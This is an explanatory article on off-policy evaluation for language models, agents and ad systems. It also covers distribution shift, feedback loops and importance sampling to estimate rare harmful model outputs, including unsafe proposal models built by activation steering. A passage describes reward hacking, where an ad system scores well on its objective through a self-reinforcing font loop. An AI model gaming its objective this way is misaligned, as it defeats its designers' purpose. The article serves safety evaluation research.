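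They tested five configurations on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were a copy of it with a different random seed, a version with another system prompt, a larger Llama model, and one that was deliberately unhelpful. Averaged over different sample sizes and numbers of trusted scores, the method ordered pairs of configurations correctly 94% of the time, compared with 38% for self-normalised importance weighting and 47% for a version with stabilised weights. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

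Some of that failure came from the token probabilities. The copy should have had weights of 1, but its effective sample size was 26% of the number of responses. Landesberg and Narayan also blame poor coverage, since only 19% to 49% of the logged responses resembled what the other three configurations typically write. But by their own formula, coverage that low would at most roughly double the minimum error. Most of the 24- to 61-fold increase they report must come from uneven weights among the responses that do overlap.

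Converting the judge's scores improved the error bars more than the ranking. The raw scores already ordered 91% of pairs correctly, but their 95% intervals never contained the true value. With conversion and better intervals, about 95% of them contained it. The "true" values were GPT-5's scores, so the experiment measures agreement with a stronger model, not with people.

The method assumes that the converted scores are right on average for each new model, even if that model writes in a different style. Landesberg and Narayan recommend testing this assumption with 50 to 200 trusted scores per model. In their experiment, the test flagged the unhelpful configuration, which the judge had overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

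Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, deal with the case where users choose the model. They combine a large log of such choices with stored prompts on which they can rerun every model, and with a small experiment that assigns models at random. The experiment shows how people rate a given output when they haven't chosen the model. If r(x, m) is the average rating there for output m on prompt x, then

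value of a model = average of r(x, m) over prompts x and the model's regenerated outputs m

Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the reruns are enough to determine this value. The large log can make the estimate more precise but isn't needed to make it valid. They compared six ways of using the log, on simulated data and on summarisation and coding tasks, and none was best in every case.

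The prompt must contain everything about the user that affects the output, and the choice of model must affect the rating only through the output. The second condition fails if people rate a response higher because they know which model wrote it. The proof covers only single exchanges, because in a longer conversation the user's unrecorded preferences shape the later messages and therefore the later outputs. The experiment must also draw its prompts from the same population as the reruns and include the kinds of output that the reruns produce.

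Evaluating an agent that takes many steps, such as one that buys something on a website, requires more than a rating at the end, because each action changes what the agent sees next. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) learns a simulator of the environment from logged sessions. The real agent chooses an action, the simulator generates the next observation, and the two alternate until the session ends. The estimate is the average predicted reward. The simulator is a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into a complete observation. This avoids the errors that build up when a model generates a page token by token, although errors can still carry over from one step to the next. Liu and colleagues report that the method ranked agents accurately on several kinds of task and did better than classic off-policy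 methods.

The approach replaces the weights with the assumption that the simulator responds as the real environment would, including to actions that are rare in the log. This assumption is less certain because the simulator favours observations that lead to sessions in which the new agent's actions are probable. An exact correction would also divide by the logging policy's probabilities, but Liu and colleagues treat these as unknown and leave them out, which they say keeps the simulation close to the logged data. On a real website, the next page depends only on what has happened so far, so favouring observations for what follows them could bias the estimate.

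Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, note that recent studies have used estimators inspired by off-policy evaluation mainly to build training objectives for aligning language models. Their own method returns to evaluation, using human ratings of an older model's responses to assess a newer one. They keep the structure of the doubly robust estimator but change its weights:

estimate = average judge score on the new responses + Σ wᵢ × (human ratingᵢ − judge scoreᵢ)

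The sum runs over the older model's rated responses. To set the weights, Xiang and colleagues convert each prompt and response into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. They then choose the weights that make the rated points match the new ones with the least total movement, a calculation called optimal transport. In its basic form, a rated response's weight is the share of new responses that are closer to it than to any other rated response. If 20% of the new responses are closest to it and the judge scored it 0.1 too high, it lowers the estimate by 0.02.

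The method doesn't use token probabilities, so it also works with models whose owners don't reveal them. In a simulation with 1,000 rated and 2,000 unrated points, repeated 200 times, ordinary importance weights were mostly close to zero and their correction almost vanished. OTROPE had the smallest average error as the two distributions moved apart. The simulated points came from simple bell-shaped distributions, where closeness is easy to define. With text, the method assumes that the judge makes similar errors on responses with similar meanings. Two solutions to a maths problem that differ in a single digit may be very close in the space, yet a judge that doesn't notice the wrong digit will grade only one of them correctly.

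## Distribution shift, feedback loops and AI safety

All the estimates so far concern changes that designers make to their own system while its users and their requests stay the same. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) also covers what happens when the world around a system changes, or when the system changes that world. It lists five practical research problems related to accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a machine learning system's designers did not intend. It cites the work on Bing's ads under two of these problems, and high-confidence off-policy methods under another, safe exploration.

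One of the two is distribution shift, a difference between the data engineers use to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. For example, a cleaning robot that has learned to use harsh chemicals on factory floors could do a lot of damage in an office. Amodei and colleagues suggest that a shift is "in some sense" a kind of counterfactual, because it involves asking what would have happened if the world had been different. They cite the ad paper among several works on causal reasoning, and warn that much work remains before such techniques scale to high-dimensional, highly complex settings. Their one-paragraph discussion offers a way to think about the problem but doesn't specify a method.

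### When the world changes instead of the system

Bottou and colleagues note that an intervention on the ad system can be viewed as a covariate shift, where only the distribution of the inputs x changes. The mathematics looks the same in both cases. Under covariate shift, each test example gets the weight p\*(x) / p₀(x), its probability in use divided by its probability in testing.

Suppose engineers test a speech recogniser on 1,000 recordings, most of them clean, and half the recordings it meets in use are noisy.

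| Recordings | Number tested | Errors | Share in testing | Share in use | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 900 | 18 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Noisy | 100 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |

The recogniser makes errors on 3.8% of the test recordings. Reweighting gives 11%, which is the better prediction for actual use.

Bing's engineers knew both probabilities in each weight because their own code drew the random numbers. The makers of the recogniser don't control who speaks into it, so they have to estimate the share of noisy recordings. If they estimate 30%, they will predict an error rate of 7.4%. Real recordings also don't fall into two distinct classes, and estimating a ratio of probabilities for whole sound files is far harder than counting noisy ones.

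The prediction also assumes that the recogniser is as accurate on each kind of recording in use as it was in testing. Suppose the new users speak a dialect in which some of the same sounds stand for different words. The error rate could double even though their recordings looked just like the old ones to the engineers. Only correct transcripts from the new users would reveal this, and engineers typically have few or none. Amodei and colleagues call the covariate shift assumption very strong and untestable, and worry that it could lead to silent failures. They had seen speech systems give wrong transcriptions of noisy speech with high confidence.

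Bing's engineers similarly assumed that users respond to a given page of ads in the same way whichever code produced it. They had better grounds for this assumption, since users can't see the code. The engineers could also check the result on a second group of pages.

Larger shifts also increase the variance of the weights. Bottou and colleagues give a formula for a simple case. If the old and new distributions are bell curves of the same width, with centres m standard deviations apart, the variance is e^(m²) − 1. That is about 1.7 when m is 1, 54 when m is 2 and 8,100 when m is 3. The 18% cut in reserves at Bing corresponds to an m of about 0.66 on a logarithmic scale, so the 22 million logged pages give estimates about as precise as roughly 14 million pages from the target policy would.

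Small shifts in many features add up. If 40 independent features each shift by half a standard deviation, m² is 10, and a million examples give only about as much information as 45 would without the shift. Bing's engineers could keep m small by choosing how widely to randomise and which changes to evaluate. No one controls the size of shifts that arise in the world, so the method is weakest for the large, unexpected ones that matter most for safety.

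### What carries over

The causal approach helps engineers ask which parts of a process stay fixed. In the ad model, two experiments with different interventions share every equation that neither intervention changes, so whatever engineers learn about a shared equation in one experiment also applies in the other. Bottou and colleagues describe this as a form of transfer learning, which means applying what a system learned in one setting to another.

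When the world changes, the relation that stays fixed may not be the one that covariate shift assumes. During a flu epidemic, more patients have flu, but flu still causes the same symptoms. A given set of symptoms is then more likely to mean flu, so the relation from symptoms to diagnosis has changed while the relation from illness to symptoms has not. Amodei and colleagues point out that assumptions like a fixed relation from illness to symptoms are usually easier to test than covariate shift. If illnesses cause the same symptoms as before, the symptoms of the new patients should be some mixture of the patterns seen earlier, and doctors can check this before they have any diagnoses. However, methods based on such assumptions need a model of how the inputs arise, and they can do very badly when that model is wrong.

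Engineers can also use partly specified models, which assume less about the data. In a linear regression, for example, they need only assume that the errors average zero for every input, whatever the errors' distribution. The same coefficients then give the best predictions even after the inputs shift. Amodei and colleagues found such models promising but underdeveloped in machine learning, and did not know whether they would work in complex settings.

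The inner confidence interval can also be used to report missing data. If 5% of the recordings in use are in a language that the test set lacks, the test results place no limit on the error rate for those recordings. Even if the error rate for the other 95% is known exactly, the overall rate could lie anywhere in a range five percentage points wide, which a single accuracy figure does not show.

In his 2015 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Two big challenges in machine learning*, Bottou explained why distribution shift matters to people who build software. A sorting routine will sort any list, so a programmer can use it for a new purpose without knowing how it works. An image recogniser may have an error rate below 1% on a particular test set but produce nonsense on different images. Bottou called this limited guarantee a "weak contract". Amodei and colleagues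 cite the talk on this point, and say that most machine learning systems reliably perform well only if the training and test distributions are identical, which is rare in practice and difficult to check.

### Systems that shape their own data

The agenda also cites the ad paper under reward hacking, where a system scores well on its formal objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Amodei and colleagues describe an ad system that shows popular ads in a larger font. The larger font brings more clicks, which make the ads look even more popular, so an ad that was briefly popular can dominate permanently. The designers wanted to use clicks to find the most useful ads, but the clicks now depend largely on the font.

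Amodei and colleagues credit this example to the ad paper, but it does not appear there. The closest passage is a caption stating that users are more likely to notice ads in the mainline. The paper does discuss feedback in ad placement at length, so the citation is still relevant to the subject.

Bottou's talk describes a different problem with fonts. A red team writes the code that recommends content on a website, and a blue team writes the code that chooses fonts and colours. The red team sometimes shows random recommendations, because it can't learn how users respond to content they have never seen. The blue team wants to emphasise what users will like. Its click model predicts that many of the random recommendations will get few clicks, so its code shows them in a smaller font.

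The red team then finds that its random recommendations rarely get clicks, and decides that it can safely explore less. When it tries to improve its click model, the changes make results worse in randomised tests, so it concludes that its original model was right.

Suppose 6% of users would click a new recommendation in the normal font and 3% would click it in the small one, while 5% click the usual recommendation. The red team's experiment correctly measures 3% for the new recommendation, because the blue team's code shows it in the small font. But the red team wants to know how good the recommendation itself is. Randomising one decision isn't enough to isolate its effect if another part of the system reacts to it, so someone would also have to vary the font or keep it the same for all recommendations.

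The talk has another example that is closer to the loop in *Concrete Problems*. Many websites model the chance of a click as a position effect times an item effect, and put the items with the highest estimated item effects in the best positions. The model assumes that the position effect is the same for all searches. Bottou supposes that it differs between two kinds of search, each with a better item (12%) and a worse one (10%), and that the model's estimate falls in between. The table shows what happens if the estimate is 0.7 for the top position and 0.3 for the second.

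| True position effects | Item on top | Estimate for top item | Estimate for second item | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | Better | 13.7% | 6.7% | Order stays |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | Worse | 11.4% | 8.0% | Order stays |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | Better | 10.3% | 13.3% | Order swaps |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | Worse | 8.6% | 16.0% | Order swaps |

In the first kind of search, whichever item starts on top stays there, even if it is the worse one. In the second kind, the items change places each time the engineers retrain the model. More data of the same kind would not help in either case, but showing the items in random order on some pages would, because each item would then appear equally often in both positions.

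Amodei and colleagues accept that an ad company can usually find and replace a system with an obviously broken feedback loop, losing some revenue in the process. They expect the problem to be worse for systems that have more complicated objectives and act over longer periods. One of their suggestions is to train the measure of success in advance, on data the system has not influenced, then leave it fixed. This keeps the system from distorting the measure through feedback, but it means the designers can't use later data to improve it.

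### Small changes after people adapt

In the talk, Bottou points to the ad paper for a possible way to handle such loops. The paper's main method rules them out with the isolation assumption, but its last part drops that assumption for very small changes. There, Bottou and colleagues ask how the system would have performed if engineers had changed a setting slightly and everyone had finished adapting before data collection began.

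For users, they assume that what matters is how relevant people expect the ads to be, based on past experience. Let Y be the average number of clicks, G the average relevance of the ads, g the relevance that users expect, and θ the setting. Then

change in Y = (∂Y/∂θ + ∂Y/∂g × ∂G/∂θ) × change in θ

Here ∂Y/∂θ is the immediate effect on clicks. The product after it is the delayed effect, which arises because the setting changes the relevance of the ads and users click more or less once they come to expect the new level. Suppose a small cut in the reserves immediately adds 0.5% to clicks but lowers relevance by 0.1 points. If users later click 8% less for each point of relevance lost, the delayed effect is −0.8%, and the cut reduces clicks by 0.3% in the long run.

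Randomised logs supply both effects of the setting, on clicks and on relevance. To estimate the effect on clicks, the engineers use

∂Y/∂θ ≈ (1/n) × Σ yᵢ × ∂ log P(pageᵢ)/∂θ

This has no ratio of new to old probabilities, so it avoids the huge weights that come with larger changes. As before, subtracting a prediction from each yᵢ reduces the noise.

Measuring the effect of users' expectations requires a separate experiment, because engineers can't set expectations directly. Bottou and colleagues propose showing slightly worse ads to randomly chosen users for a while, and then treating everyone the same again. Any remaining difference in clicks comes from what the chosen users have learned to expect. The experiment would also show how long those expectations take to recover.

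Advertisers need a different model. Bottou and colleagues assume that each one chooses the bid that maximises the value of its clicks minus their cost. At the best bid, a slightly higher one would bring extra clicks worth exactly what they cost, so

value of a click = (∂cost/∂bid) / (∂clicks/∂bid)

If a slightly higher bid brings 20 more clicks a week and costs $30 more, a click is worth $1.50 to that advertiser. Once the engineers know these values, they can calculate how every advertiser would adjust its bid after a small change to the system, accounting for the other advertisers' adjustments.

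To measure the two slopes, the engineers would have to randomise the bids, but advertisers expect to pay according to the bids they entered. Bottou and colleagues instead randomise the estimated chance of a click. Because the engine ranks ads by bid times estimate, this selects the same ads as randomising the bid would, and the engine can still charge prices based on the real bids.

The analysis has gaps. The data contain no information about advertisers whose bids are too low for their ads to appear, and little about those whose ads appear rarely. Both slopes are zero for advertisers who bid extremely high to capture every opportunity, and capping their bids gives only a minimum value for a click. The user model assumes that all users react to relevance in the same way, and it leaves out people who switch to another search engine. Bottou and colleagues give the derivation but no experiment.

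The analysis also has to start from a stable state, which the items that keep changing places in Bottou's talk never reach. Where either item can stay on top, there are two stable states, and the effect of a tiny change near one doesn't show what would happen in the other. The formulas also aren't guaranteed to hold for large changes, such as replacing a whole model with a new one.

### Estimating rare harmful outputs

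Safety researchers now use importance sampling to estimate how often a language model does something harmful. The same technique produced the Bing weights, but the safety researchers can decide where to collect the data. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions (2026)* defines the risk of a query as the probability that the model's response to it is harmful, according to a given judge.

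Suppose that probability is one in a million. In 100,000 ordinary responses, there is a 90% chance of seeing no harmful one at all. To estimate the rate with a standard error of 20%, researchers would need about 25 million responses. They can instead take responses from a second model, the proposal model, that is more likely to produce harmful ones, and correct for the difference:

risk ≈ (1/k) × Σ hᵢ × P_target(responseᵢ) / P_proposal(responseᵢ)

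Here k is the number of responses, and hᵢ is 1 if response i is harmful and 0 if it isn't. If the proposal model gives a harmful response 10% of the time, 1,000 responses will include about 100 harmful ones. If each of these is 100,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate is (100 × 1/100,000) / 1,000, or one in a million.

In this example, all the harmful responses have the same weight, which is unrealistic. The ideal proposal would produce only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the original model produces them, but researchers generally can't sample from it. With a real proposal model, the weights vary, and they can vary enormously when responses are long. If the proposal rarely produces some type of harmful response that the original model does produce, the estimate will usually be too low.

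*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) traces low-probability estimation for language models to Wu and Hilton (2025), who applied importance sampling to the inputs. Their method suits the different question of how often a model's behaviour goes wrong across many possible prompts. The 2026 paper also describes later work that builds unsafe proposal models by activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Reweighting responses from these models needed far fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

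*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that doesn't use a proposal model. It takes all its samples from the original model, but stops at intervals to shift effort towards unfinished responses that look more likely to end in the rare event. Weights correct for this extra effort. If an unfinished response stands for 1% of the probability and the researchers continue it in ten different ways, each continuation stands for 0.1%. They report that the method is more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling on safety tasks with both small and large models. It still depends on recognising which unfinished responses are likely to end in the rare event, so a harmful response that starts out looking harmless gets no extra effort.

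The rate of harmful responses that the public experiences depends on what people ask, so even an exact estimate of the risk for one query isn't enough to predict it. Suppose a model's risk of a harmful response is one in a million on most queries and one in a thousand on a rare kind. If that kind grows from 0.01% of queries to 1%, the overall rate rises about tenfold, although the model hasn't changed. This change in the queries is a covariate shift, and developers can correct for it only if they notice it.

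### Replaying conversations before release

Developers can also test a new model on realistic queries by rerunning recorded conversations before release and looking for harmful responses directly.

Such a test can miss rare failures. If developers rerun 100,000 independent conversations and find no serious failure, they can be 95% confident that the rate for similar conversations is below about 3 in 100,000. That still allows up to about 30,000 failures in a billion conversations. Developers could use importance sampling to test more of the queries that look most dangerous.

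Messages after the first are harder to replay because users wrote them in reply to the old model. For example, a user's answer to the old model's question makes no sense if the new model solves the problem without asking. Developers can keep the recorded conversation up to some point and replace only the next response. This shows how the new model would behave if it took over from the old one, but it may behave differently in conversations it has been part of from the start. To estimate how it behaves in those, developers would have to weight the recorded conversations by the probability of every earlier response, or simulate the user. People may also start asking for new things once a model can do them, and the old conversations contain few such requests.
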